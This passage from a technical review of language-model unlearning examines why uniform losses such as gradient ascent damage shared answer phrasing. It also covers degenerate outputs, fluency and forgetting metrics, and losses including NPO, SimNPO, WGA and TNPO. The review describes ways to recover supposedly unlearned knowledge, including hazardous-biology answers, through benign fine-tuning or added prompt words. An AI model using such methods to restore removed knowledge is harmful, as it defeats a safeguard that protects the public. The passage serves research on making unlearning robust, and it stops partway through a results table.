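Yoon and colleagues mainly study relearning, in which harmless further training brings back forgotten material. They compared two kinds of harmless data. One contained other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces and genres. The other contained full-name questions about authors in the retain set, with answers such as "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa."

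Training on full-name questions about other people brought back 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Training on facts about the forgotten authors brought back none, even after 47 steps, which suggests that relearning does not work by reviving associations with a person. As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave a retrained model the same further training. It never produced a forgotten name, so the new data cannot have supplied the answers.

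They also compared the unlearned models' average gradients on each dataset. The gradient from full-name questions about other authors pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the forgotten answers, and the hidden vectors were similar too. Both similarities were considerably lower for other facts about the forgotten authors. This supports the shared-weights explanation, in which an update to one answer also affects others with the same form. However, the measurements cover whole answers, so they cannot separate the effect of "The" from that of the other tokens.

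The pattern also appeared outside TOFU, with material the model had learned in ordinary pretraining rather than from a synthetic dataset. After unlearning Harry Potter trivia from Llama-2-7B with gradient ascent, Yoon and colleagues trained the model on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers about Harry Potter recovered strongly. Training on paragraphs about Harry Potter himself had little effect, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Yoon and colleagues had chosen the ten questions for their similar form, however, so the result may not extend to a forget set of varied prose.

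### Varying the questions

If rigid phrasing directs the updates towards the template, less rigid phrasing should spread them more evenly. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the full-name questions before unlearning, but left the stored answers unchanged, including their stock openings. One reworded question ends with "can you identify this individual by name?"

With the reworded questions, the ratio of template loss to name loss settled near 1 instead of continuing to rise. Supplying the opening of the answer recovered the name in 0.3 of cases after 25 unlearning steps and in none at later checkpoints. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep:

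| Test questions | Average score, original wording | Average score, varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.161 | 0.313 |
| Real authors | 0.401 | 0.485 |
| World facts | 0.606 | 0.610 |

Changing the questions can protect phrasing in the answers because a different question leads to a different hidden vector at the start of the answer. This lowers the cosine similarity $c$ in the calculation above, so a push on "The" in one answer carries over less to the others.

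The rise from 0.161 to 0.313 could come partly from shorter training, and not only from a better choice of what to suppress. The model had memorised the answers in response to the original questions, so the names probably started with lower probabilities when the wording was unfamiliar and would be forgotten sooner. Yoon and colleagues did find that varied questions reduced the number of steps needed for forgetting, and they credit part of the improvement in retained scores to this.

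Under the original wording, overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.84 on world facts but 0.10 on the retain set, whose answers use the same phrasing as the forget set. Shared phrasing may not be the only cause of this damage, because the retain and forget sets are also both about invented authors.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that unlearning changes the model's answers most on the retain examples closest to the forget set in the model's hidden space. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports earlier research in which the most affected questions were those with syntax similar to the forgotten ones. For example, unlearning the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" can damage the answer to the same question about Donald Trump. The two people have no connection, so a shared topic is unlikely to explain the damage.

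An evaluation that reuses retain questions from training can miss this kind of damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes models that seem to forget and retain well on such an evaluation but show significant over-forgetting on a broader test, which includes questions with similar syntax.

### Near-certain words that stay in place

Not every structural token falls. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, list the probabilities of 29 tokens before and after unlearning the Harry Potter books with NPO. They sorted the tokens by hand into 14 that relate to the books and 15 that do not. NPO is a useful comparison because it gives every token in an answer the same weight, as gradient ascent does, although its overall push fades. A selection, converted from their percentage changes:

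| Token | Before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| "by" | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| "the" | 57.8% | 36.1% |
| "a" | 30.5% | 14.4% |
| "Ron" | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| "Snape" | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| "Az" (in Azkaban) | 98.8% | 48.4% |
| "oldemort" (in Voldemort) | 99.6% | about 0% |

Ten of the 15 ordinary tokens started with a probability above 99%, and none of the ten lost probability. The articles "the" and "a" did lose probability, at positions where the model was already unsure which word would follow. The one-token rule predicts both results. "Function words" is therefore too broad a description of what a uniform loss damages, since a preposition that the grammar requires can keep its probability while an article with several good alternatives becomes less likely.

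The same rule applies to the names "Ron" and "Snape", whose probabilities barely changed, as Eldan and Russinovich had feared for "Ron". But starting probability doesn't explain everything. "Oldemort" started out about as certain as "Snape" and lost nearly all its probability, while "phoenix" started at 67% and rose. Snape and Voldemort both appear throughout the novels, so counting repetitions would not distinguish them either.

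NPO also removed only part of the knowledge in the researchers' main Harry Potter experiment, where the score for remembered facts fell from 40.0 to 25.2. If the token probabilities come from a run with similarly partial unlearning, they probably describe an early stage, like the long period of little change in the toy calculation, when even a repeated token would still appear unaffected.

Yang and colleagues also tested their own loss, which puts more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. It lowered the probability of "Snape" by 90% and "Ron" by 27%. It also lowered the probability of some ordinary words that the model had predicted with near-certainty, including "us" by 16% and "We" by 8%. Near-certainty had protected both the names and the ordinary words, so a loss that removes this protection without distinguishing between them also suppresses some of the grammar.

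### Models that stop responding to the prompt

At the opposite extreme are models that unlearning has wrecked. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied which words of a prompt still influence such a model. Their tool, UNPACT, deletes one prompt token at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the contribution of the token $x_i$ is

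$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},\, y),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A large positive value means that the answer depends on that word.

One study applied UNPACT to three models and six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term. When a model had lost a fact without collapsing, it had usually stopped relying on the words that used to lead to the answer. On questions about news articles, models still relied on largely the same words in 70% of the cases where they answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they had lost the answer.

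The models often still contained the facts. Adding an instruction such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" recovered 51% of the lost answers about news, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those about hazardous biology. The researchers tried different subsets of the important words, which gave a model several chances to answer correctly and probably inflates the figure for biology, where the questions are multiple-choice. Still, the result agrees with that of Yoon and colleagues, who also recovered answers that seemed lost by changing only the prompt.

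No prompt token influenced the output of the collapsed models, which produced the same kind of nonsense, such as a row of dots, whatever the question was. Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute this to a loss that penalises all tokens alike. In their example, "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" relate to the target knowledge, but they argue that unlearning also disrupted the model's reliance on "When", "did" and "get".

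The observation is informative, but the explanation is inferred from examples. If a model answers every prompt with dots, its output does not depend on any prompt token, whatever caused the collapse. Zhang, Qian and colleagues did not train a comparison model in which the forget loss spared common words. They also note that collapse typically follows when training continues too long or without a retain term, and a loss with no lower bound would cause trouble under the same conditions.

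### Signal and noise in the gradient

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, state the case against uniform losses mathematically. An answer of $T$ tokens produces one gradient $g_i$ per token, and a uniform loss adds them all up. They suppose that changing the model's weights in certain directions removes the target knowledge, and call the set of these directions $\mathcal{U}$. The part of the total gradient within $\mathcal{U}$ is the signal, and the part perpendicular to $\mathcal{U}$ is noise, which mainly interferes with what the model should retain.

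They then assume that tokens carrying the knowledge, a set they call $\mathcal{K}$, have gradients that lie on average within $\mathcal{U}$, while all other tokens have gradients that are on average perpendicular to it. If token $i$ has weight $\omega_i$, the expected noise satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{noise}\|^2 \;\le\; \bigl(1+\rho(T-1)\bigr)\sum_{i}\omega_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i^{\perp}\|^2,$$

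where $g_i^{\perp}$ is the perpendicular part of $g_i$ and $\rho$ limits how strongly these parts correlate between tokens.

The correlation term corresponds to the effect of repetition. Five unrelated gradients of length 1 add up to a vector with a squared length of 5, because they point in different directions, while five identical ones give a squared length of 25. Wu and Zhou apply the formula to tokens within one answer, but the same arithmetic holds for the opening "The" in five different answers.

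Under these assumptions, dropping the structural tokens leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise. Wu and Zhou conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor on the order of $T/|\mathcal{K}|$. For the answer about Al-Kuwaiti, where the name makes up three of the 22 words, the factor would be about seven.

Wu and Zhou derive that factor as the ratio of two upper bounds, one on the noise with all tokens and one on the noise with selected tokens. But the actual noise with all tokens could be well below its bound, in which case selection would help less than the factor suggests. The factor is therefore a plausible estimate of the scale of the gain, but not a guarantee.

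It also requires structural words to produce most of the noise, and at the start of training they may not. Suppose that a gradient's length is proportional to the push on its token, and that the model gives each of the 19 structural words a probability of 99% and each of the three words of the name 95.7%. The squared pushes then add up to 0.0019 for the structural words and 0.0055 for the name. Structural words can produce most of the noise if their gradients align or once their probabilities have begun to fall, so leaving them out should help more as training continues.

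Wu and Zhou's strongest assumption is that structural gradients are perpendicular to forgetting. This assumes much of their conclusion, because it rules out by definition that suppressing a structural token could help to remove a fact. Forgetting is usually tested by checking whether a model gives the name when asked, and by that test suppressing the template evidently does help. The models of Yoon and colleagues stopped giving names that they could still produce after the right opening. Wu and Zhou could reply that this only hides the name, and that only removing it should count as signal. The assumption is more reasonable under that stricter definition, though few benchmarks measure forgetting so strictly.

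Some evidence suggests that models handle facts and grammar differently. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tests this by flattening attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on particular earlier tokens. Flattening it in only a few early layers raised the loss on factual tokens much more than on function words. Recalling a name therefore seems to require more precise attention to specific words than producing grammatical text does.

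Even if the model computes the two kinds of token differently, their gradients may not be perpendicular, because both kinds pass through the same later layers and training on either can change those layers. If the gradients partly overlap, leaving out the structural tokens removes some of the signal along with the noise, and the gain is smaller than Wu and Zhou's factor.

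## How suppressed tokens become broken responses, and how the damage is measured

Unlearning scores each token after the correct preceding text. But when the model answers a user, each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written, so an early mistake can change everything that follows.

### From one bad token to a bad answer

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Lowering a token's probability therefore doesn't change the output until another token becomes more probable. If unlearning lowers the probability of the opening word "The" from 99% to 60%, the model still writes "The". Once another token overtakes it, the model writes that token instead, and all its later predictions build on an opening that neither training nor unlearning covered. This is one reason a model can seem intact for many unlearning steps and then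 fail abruptly.

If the model samples tokens at random instead, small risks add up. With a 2% chance of a nonsensical token at each position, 36% of 22-token answers and 87% of 100-token answers contain at least one.

Departing from the stored answer does not harm fluency if the new token also fits. Fluency suffers when the new token rarely occurs in that position, because the model must then continue text unlike anything it learned from. The usual retain loss does not teach it to recover, since that loss also scores tokens only after correct text.

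In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, which appeared in July 2026, Amit Peleg, Naman Deep Singh and colleagues argue that an error at the first token spreads irreversibly, because the model never reaches the later tokens that it would have predicted correctly. Their own unlearning method therefore gives the first token of an answer half of the total weight and divides the rest equally:

$$w_1 = \tfrac12, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2(|y|-1)} \quad (t \ge 2),$$

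where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Their ablations do not compare this weighting with equal weights, so they leave open how much it helps. Better evidence for the cascade comes from the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, in which supplying the correct opening brought back most of the forgotten names.

### Loops, random words and cut-off answers

Peleg and colleagues quote many broken replies from models unlearned with GradDiff and PDU. The last column below is an inference from how models generate text, not a measurement.

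| Failure | Example | Change in probabilities that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One-word loop | "space space space space" | The same token ranks first at almost every position |
| Repeated phrase | "roche genentech ceo roche genentech ceo" | Each token makes the next one in the cycle the most likely |
| Runaway pattern | "Pad 14 14 15 16 17 18 19 20" | One odd token wins, and the model then continues the pattern |
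| Random words | "The G V I C C is the first to be named" | No sensible token leads, so the top rank changes erratically |
| Cut-off answer | "The" | The marker that ends an answer overtakes the next word |

For a model to get stuck in a loop, a token must remain the most likely next token even after the model has just written it. Gradient ascent can create such a token because it also raises the scores of tokens other than the ones it suppresses. Each repetition then makes another more likely, since language models learn to continue patterns in the preceding text. In the launch-pad example, the model had lost the answer to the question but could still extend a sequence, so it counted correctly.

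Answers can also run too long. If the forget loss covers the end marker of each stored answer, gradient ascent suppresses that marker along with the words. When asked how much deeper the Challenger Deep is than Mount Everest is tall, the original model replied "11,034 meters." and stopped. The GradDiff model gave the same number, added two more numbers, and then generated an apology for inserting an extra digit. It was still generating text when it reached the evaluation's 50-token limit, so a reply that breaks off mid-sentence does not necessarily count as a cut-off answer in the table.

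*RA²* (2026) counts empty, extremely short and highly repetitive outputs together, which covers most of these failures. In its test, which allowed up to 32 new tokens per answer, models unlearned with gradient ascent and GradDiff produced degenerate text throughout.

### Measures of fluency

The most common automatic measure looks for repetition. Researchers give the model several hundred general requests from a collection called AlpacaEval and count the n-grams in its replies, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. If $f_n(g)$ is the share of n-gram $g$ among all n-grams of that length, the entropy is

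$$H_n = -\sum_g f_n(g)\log_2 f_n(g).$$

The entropy of token pairs is 0 bits when a text repeats one word endlessly, 1 bit when it alternates endlessly between two words, and 6.6 bits when it contains 100 pairs, all different. The published score combines the entropies of pairs and triples. Its values run into the hundreds, although the entropy of a 1,000-token reply cannot exceed 10 bits, so researchers evidently multiply by a constant. They call the score "repetitiveness", but a higher value means less repetition.

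Entropy rises with variety of any kind, so a string of random words scores high. Short replies score low even when they are flawless, because a ten-token answer contains only nine pairs of adjacent tokens and cannot exceed 3.2 bits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Bigr).$$

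*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a measure of fluency. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the perplexity after unlearning by the base model's:

$$\text{PPL ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{unlearned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{base}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no overall change, while a ratio of 1,000 means the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens has fallen by a factor of 1,000.

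Perplexity rises sharply when a model collapses. In *RA²*, gradient ascent raised the perplexity per word of correct exam answers from 1.58 to 3.57 × 10²⁴. But perplexity is calculated by having the model predict each token from the human text before it, never from its own output, so it cannot measure the cascade. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show which tokens were damaged. In a ten-token sentence, perplexity rises by the same factor, about 10,000, whether one near-certain token falls to a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ or all ten fall to 10⁻⁴.

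*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* applies a similar idea to grammar alone. It counts fluency as preserved across a dataset if the average loss on function words rises by no more than a small tolerance. With 20 function words and a tolerance of 0.1, the total permitted increase is 2, and all of it could fall on an answer's first word. That would cut the word's probability to 14% of its former value, which could easily derail a generated answer.

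Other measures are based on the text the model writes. Zhai and colleagues run a gibberish classifier on replies to forget-set questions, and *ALTER* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade fluency. Peleg and colleagues had a language model label replies as gibberish or not, then compared its labels with those of 14 people and found that they differed in only 4 of 278 cases. These methods can recognise both loops and random words, but they miss fluent falsehoods, and their scores cover only the questions the researchers chose.

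A win rate compares whole answers. A judge sees the replies of the unlearned and original models to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. With $W$ wins for the unlearned model, $L$ losses and $T$ ties,

$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot\frac{W + \tfrac12 T}{W+L+T}.$$

The original model scores 50% against itself. Ties move the score towards 50%, so a model that does worse on one request in five and ties on the rest still scores 40%.

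Comparing two answers is also harder than spotting gibberish. In the same user study, the participants who rated a reply agreed unanimously on 95.9% of the gibberish questions, but on only 54.1% of the comparisons. Peleg and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the answers changed the automatic judge's verdict in 55.3% of cases, excluding pairs it called a tie both times. They therefore counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. A win rate of 10% is a clear sign of damage, but a difference of a few points between two win rates means little.

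### How gibberish passes a forgetting test

Many forgetting scores measure how little of the stored answer remains. ROUGE-L recall, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the stored answer, then divides its length by the length of the stored answer. A model that repeats the 22-word sentence about Al-Kuwaiti but gives another name has forgotten the fact, yet it scores 19/22, or 0.86. A reply of "always always always" scores 0, which counts as better forgetting.

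Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, build such scores into a single measure of the trade-off between forgetting and retaining:

$$\text{trade-off} = \frac{\text{model utility}}{\text{mean of ROUGE and probability on the forget set}}.$$

With a utility of 0.6, a model gets a combined score of 2 if its forget-set scores average 0.3, and 60 if they average 0.01. Nonsense about the forgotten topics does not lower model utility, so it can raise the combined score without limit.

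Extraction strength, which Yüce and colleagues report, has the same weakness. It equals $1-k/T$, where $T$ is the length of the stored answer and $k$ is the length of the shortest opening after which the model reproduces the rest exactly. Gibberish scores 0, and Yüce and colleagues note that a reply with only the last token wrong does too.

A language model judge that checks whether a response contains the fact can recognise paraphrases, but it also counts gibberish as successful forgetting, because gibberish doesn't contain the fact either. JensUn, a method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), illustrates this problem. It trains a model towards the phrase "No idea", repeated to match the length of the stored answer. Yüce and colleagues tested JensUn and eight other methods on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their forgetting score is the percentage drop in the judge's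 rating of the model's answers to forget-set questions, using its best answer across several rewordings of each question. Their table also includes RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of forget-set text.

| Model | Forgetting score | MMLU | Repetitiveness (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 66.6 | 546 | 50% |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 65.3 | 236 | 11% |
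| RMU | 87.2 | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5% |
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 66.1 | 545 | 48% |

JensUn had the best forgetting score of the nine methods but produced by far the worst writing. Shorter replies could explain part of the fall in entropy, but the answers had also become much worse, as measured by win rate. These were replies to general requests, so the damage extended well beyond questions about the invented authors.

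JensUn's loops probably have a different cause from those of gradient ascent, because its training target is itself repetitive. The settings may also have contributed. Yüce and colleagues tuned each method on TOFU to maximise the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets, which doesn't measure the quality of other answers. In their experiment on forgetting real public figures, which used a different model, JensUn's repetitiveness score stayed close to the original model's (523 against 529), and its win rate was 46.5%. All the results come from single runs.

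### Why multiple-choice scores miss broken writing

JensUn and RMU have the same MMLU score in this table, although only one of the models could still write. MMLU is a collection of exam questions with four options each. The usual evaluation takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. If unlearning gave the word "always" a probability of 99.99% after every question, the MMLU score would not change as long as the ranking of the four options' probabilities stayed the same.

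Peleg and colleagues produced a clear case while tuning PDU on Qwen3.5-9B. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and kept the weights of the two losses equal:

| Learning rate | MMLU | Repetitiveness (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8 | 808 | 50% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.1 | 698 | 35.4% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.4 | 565 | 22.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.9 | 547 | 21.7% |
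| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.8 | 262 | 4.0% |

MMLU scores varied by about one point while the model almost entirely lost its ability to answer ordinary requests. A researcher who checked only MMLU would have had no reason to reject the last setting. Because multiple-choice scores can miss this damage, *ALTER* grades fluency on open-ended answers to the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge.

### Damage near the forget set

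Unlearning can also severely damage a model's replies about the forgotten topics while changing little else. Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one at a time: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. After GradDiff, 84.1% of the replies to forget-set questions were gibberish, up from 0.4%. But MMLU fell only from 58.0 to 57.2 and the repetitiveness score from 752 to 722, and the win rate was 47.4%.

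The damage was smaller on questions further from the unlearned topic. Accuracy on other facts about the same subjects, such as the shuttle's first flight, fell from 44.0% to 17.3%, while accuracy on the most distant related topics fell from 57.2% to 47.0%. The "space space space" loop was a reply to one of the nearby questions, about a friend who travelled to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, even though that fact was not in any forget set.

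A single word from the forget set can trigger a failure. In another experiment, Peleg and colleagues trained the model to forget only the Challenger disaster and used retain questions about other space missions, so the word "Challenger" occurred only in the forget set. They then asked ten harmless questions containing the word, about subjects such as the ocean trench and the muscle car. They describe GradDiff's answers as consistently degraded, often repetitive or incoherent. In one printed answer, however, the GradDiff model correctly named Dodge as the maker of the car, while the original model had said Chrysler.

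Writing "challenger" in lower case did not improve GradDiff's answers. RMU produced gibberish for all ten questions when the word was capitalised, but plausible answers when it was in lower case. RMU's damage was evidently tied to one particular token, while GradDiff's was broader.

Accuracy on a wider set of questions supports this reading. After GradDiff, it fell from 70% to 42% on questions that shared words with the forget set, from 36% to 6% on questions that shared its sentence patterns, and from 86% to 64% on questions about unrelated general knowledge. Yet the same model scored 56.8 on MMLU, only 1.2 points below the original. The two tests use different questions, but the contrast suggests that the model kept much of its knowledge and lost some of its ability to express it in an answer.

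### Damage to other text

Ataee and Triantafillou's September 2026 evaluation framework includes a perplexity check on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and WikiText. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity from WMDP.

| Method | Forget text | Related text to keep | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
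| Gradient ascent | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ |
| GradDiff | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10² |
| NPO | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 |
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 |

Gradient ascent and GradDiff damaged forget-set text, related text, and general text. NPO left general text almost untouched but damaged related text nearly as badly as forget-set text. An evaluation that used only forget-set and general text would have missed the damage to related text.

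Ataee and Triantafillou regard higher perplexity on the forget text as compatible with successful unlearning. This is true of a moderate increase, but uniform guessing would give a perplexity of only about 128,000, so a ratio of 10⁷² can arise only if the model is extremely confident in wrong tokens.

Large increases in perplexity do not always come with similarly large drops in accuracy. DPO, which trains a model to prefer a substitute reply, raised perplexity on the related text by a factor of 10²⁸, but accuracy on related MMLU subjects fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Multiple-choice scoring may miss the damage, or the damage may occur on passages of text but not on exam questions.

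The ratios also depend on the benchmark, and for most runs on TOFU they stayed close to 1. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that removing a small amount of recently learned data may require little change to the model, but they note that a nearly unchanged model may also have failed to forget.

### Damage from repeated requests

A company that receives deletion requests over several months has to apply unlearning to a model it has already altered. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* by removing ten books from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one after another, with a single pass through each. They assessed general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench, a test in which a judge grades the model's replies in conversation.

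Gradient ascent and a version of GradDiff with an added random-text loss both collapsed at later requests. The decline was sudden, as one would expect if structural tokens lose probability without visible effect until other tokens become more likely. On a second model, Mistral-7B, Dou and colleagues stopped after six books because many methods had collapsed, with GradDiff failing after the fourth. Gradient ascent and GradDiff had the lowest overlap with the removed books at the later requests on this model, so they appeared to remove the books most effectively while the model's output was breaking down.

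Repeated requests do not always end this way. Peleg and colleagues used GradDiff to unlearn four topics in turn, and the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score. They tuned the learning rate and the retain-loss weight, and matched each forget question with a retain question of similar form. Their forget sets were also far smaller than a book, with 25 facts per topic. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these precautions mattered most.

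## Losses that stop pushing, and training terms that protect other text

Gradient ascent lowers a target token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$ at each step, so it pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is already near zero. Most remedies multiply this push by a weight that shrinks as unlearning proceeds. Others limit how much the model can change, or add a training term that counteracts the push using text the model should keep.

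### One weight for the whole answer

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from the preference method DPO by dropping the preferred reply and keeping only the rejected one, which is the answer to forget. Let $r$ be the current probability of the whole answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

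and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

$r$ and $W$ both start at 1. As the answer becomes improbable, $W$ approaches zero and the updates shrink. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly this happens. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

All tokens in an answer share this weight, so NPO does not change how the push is divided among them, and damage to the phrasing can protect the fact. Suppose that 15 template tokens each fall to 0.9 of their original probability while the name's probability stays the same. Then $r$ is $0.9^{15}$, or 0.21, and with $\beta = 1$ the weight drops to 0.34. If instead the name falls to 1% of its original probability while the template is intact, the weight drops to 0.02, which protects the template from much further damage. The outcome depends on which falls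 first, and in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues the template usually did.

A smaller $\beta$ reduces this side effect but also weakens the brake. The middle column below shows the two-token calculation for a one-token answer that the model originally gave with near certainty.

| $\beta$ | Time to fall from 1% to 0.01% | Weight after the 15 template tokens slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient ascent) | 2.3 | 1 |
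| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 0.62 |
| 1 | about 2,500 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, making ten passes through the forget set and averaging results over five seeds. On the 5% split, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% split, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

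*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO weakens its updates too late. Because unlearning starts from the original model, $W$ is close to 1 for every answer, and NPO at first acts like gradient ascent. On TOFU's 5% split, most weights were still near 1 in the first epoch, and utility dropped more in the early epochs than under the paper's alternative method. NPO also forgot answers unevenly, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

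Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces $r$ with the geometric mean $g$ of the answer's token probabilities, which involves no comparison with the original model. In its standard form, the weight becomes

$$W = \frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2g^{\beta}}{1+g^{\beta}}, \qquad g = p(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}.$$

This largely removes the side effect described above. If the 15 slipping tokens belong to a 20-token answer that began near certainty, $g$ is 0.92 and the second factor is still 0.96 at $\beta = 1$. However, the loss is also slower to stop pushing down any single token. If one token in that answer falls to a probability of one in a million while the other 19 stay near certain, the second factor is 0.67, so the loss keeps pushing down a token that the model already almost never predicts.

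SimNPO also does less about the early steps than its motivation suggests. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the original model gave the forget answers a $g$ of about 0.99, which puts the second factor above 0.97 for any $\beta$ up to 5. Early on, SimNPO is therefore close to gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length. This division gives short answers more weight, and the researchers found that it improved GradDiff even without the second factor.

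On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B-chat, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the retrained model. Some of NPO's replies repeated the same text, while SimNPO's were closer to those of the retrained model. The gain was larger on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the models unlearned the books, their score on knowledge they should keep fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO.

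These results depend heavily on settings. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) ran SimNPO on the 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Utility stayed at 0.597 because SimNPO hardly changed the model, which still gave the stored answers a probability of 0.84 and reproduced 73% of their wording.

### A weight for each token

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, blame gradient ascent's damage on the factor $1/p$ in its gradient. They counteract it by multiplying each token's loss by a power of the token's own probability, $p^{\alpha}$, and call the method weighted gradient ascent (WGA). With this weight, the push on a logit fades as the token becomes improbable:

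| Probability | Gradient ascent | WGA, $\alpha = 1$ | WGA, $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 5$, weight also differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 | −0.039 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.000009 | −0.000095 |

The two WGA columns assume that training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, which gives a push of $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$. If training differentiates the weight as well, the loss at one position is $p^{\alpha}\log p$ and the push is

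$$p^{\alpha}(1-p)(1+\alpha\log p).$$

This loss has a minimum at $p = e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 37% for $\alpha = 1$ and 82% for $\alpha = 5$. Below that probability, training makes the token more likely again. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ on the 5% split and reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.774 to 0.005. Greedy decoding would still output tokens with a probability of 82%, so the researchers evidently held the weight fixed.

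To justify the weight, they introduce a measure called the G-effect. For a forget loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ and the ordinary prediction loss $R$ on some dataset $D$, it is the dot product

$$\nabla R(D)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(D_f).$$

A small unlearning step changes $R$ by roughly $-\eta$ times this number. A negative G-effect therefore means that the step raises the loss, which is intended on the forget set but is damage on other data. With Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, gradient ascent's G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and its G-effect on other data followed a similar course and scale. Most of this happened between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and the layers nearest the input had the largest values. Under WGA, the effect on other data was much smaller than the effect on the forget set. Wang and colleagues compare WGA's weight to early stopping.

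The G-effect helps show when damage occurs during unlearning, but it cannot separate lost grammar from lost facts because $R$ averages over all tokens. Its derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

WGA's weight is largest where the model is most confident, which is often on the phrasing, and an average of this kind would hide that drawback. Gradient ascent pushes down a name with 60% probability 40 times as hard as an article with 99%. With WGA, the ratio falls to 3.3 at $\alpha = 5$ and to 1.2 at $\alpha = 7$, the setting Wang and colleagues used on the 10% split. If several answers share the article, their combined push on it can easily exceed the push on the name. The fading does keep a structural token from sinking forever, but much of it comes only after the token has fallen far enough for another to overtake it.

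Token-wise NPO (TNPO), from the same researchers, compares each token's probability $p$ with its own original value $p_0$:

$$W_i = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}.$$

Every token starts with a weight of 1, so confident tokens get no extra emphasis. Damage to the template also no longer lowers the name's weight. In the example with 15 slipping tokens, at $\beta = 4$, the template tokens have a weight of 0.79 and the name keeps its weight of 1.

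Wang and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, adding a KL term to each. These are their results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split. In the last column, values closer to 0 are better.

| Method | Extraction strength, retained data | Extraction strength, forget set | Model utility | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.828 | 0.774 | 0.635 | −32.1 |
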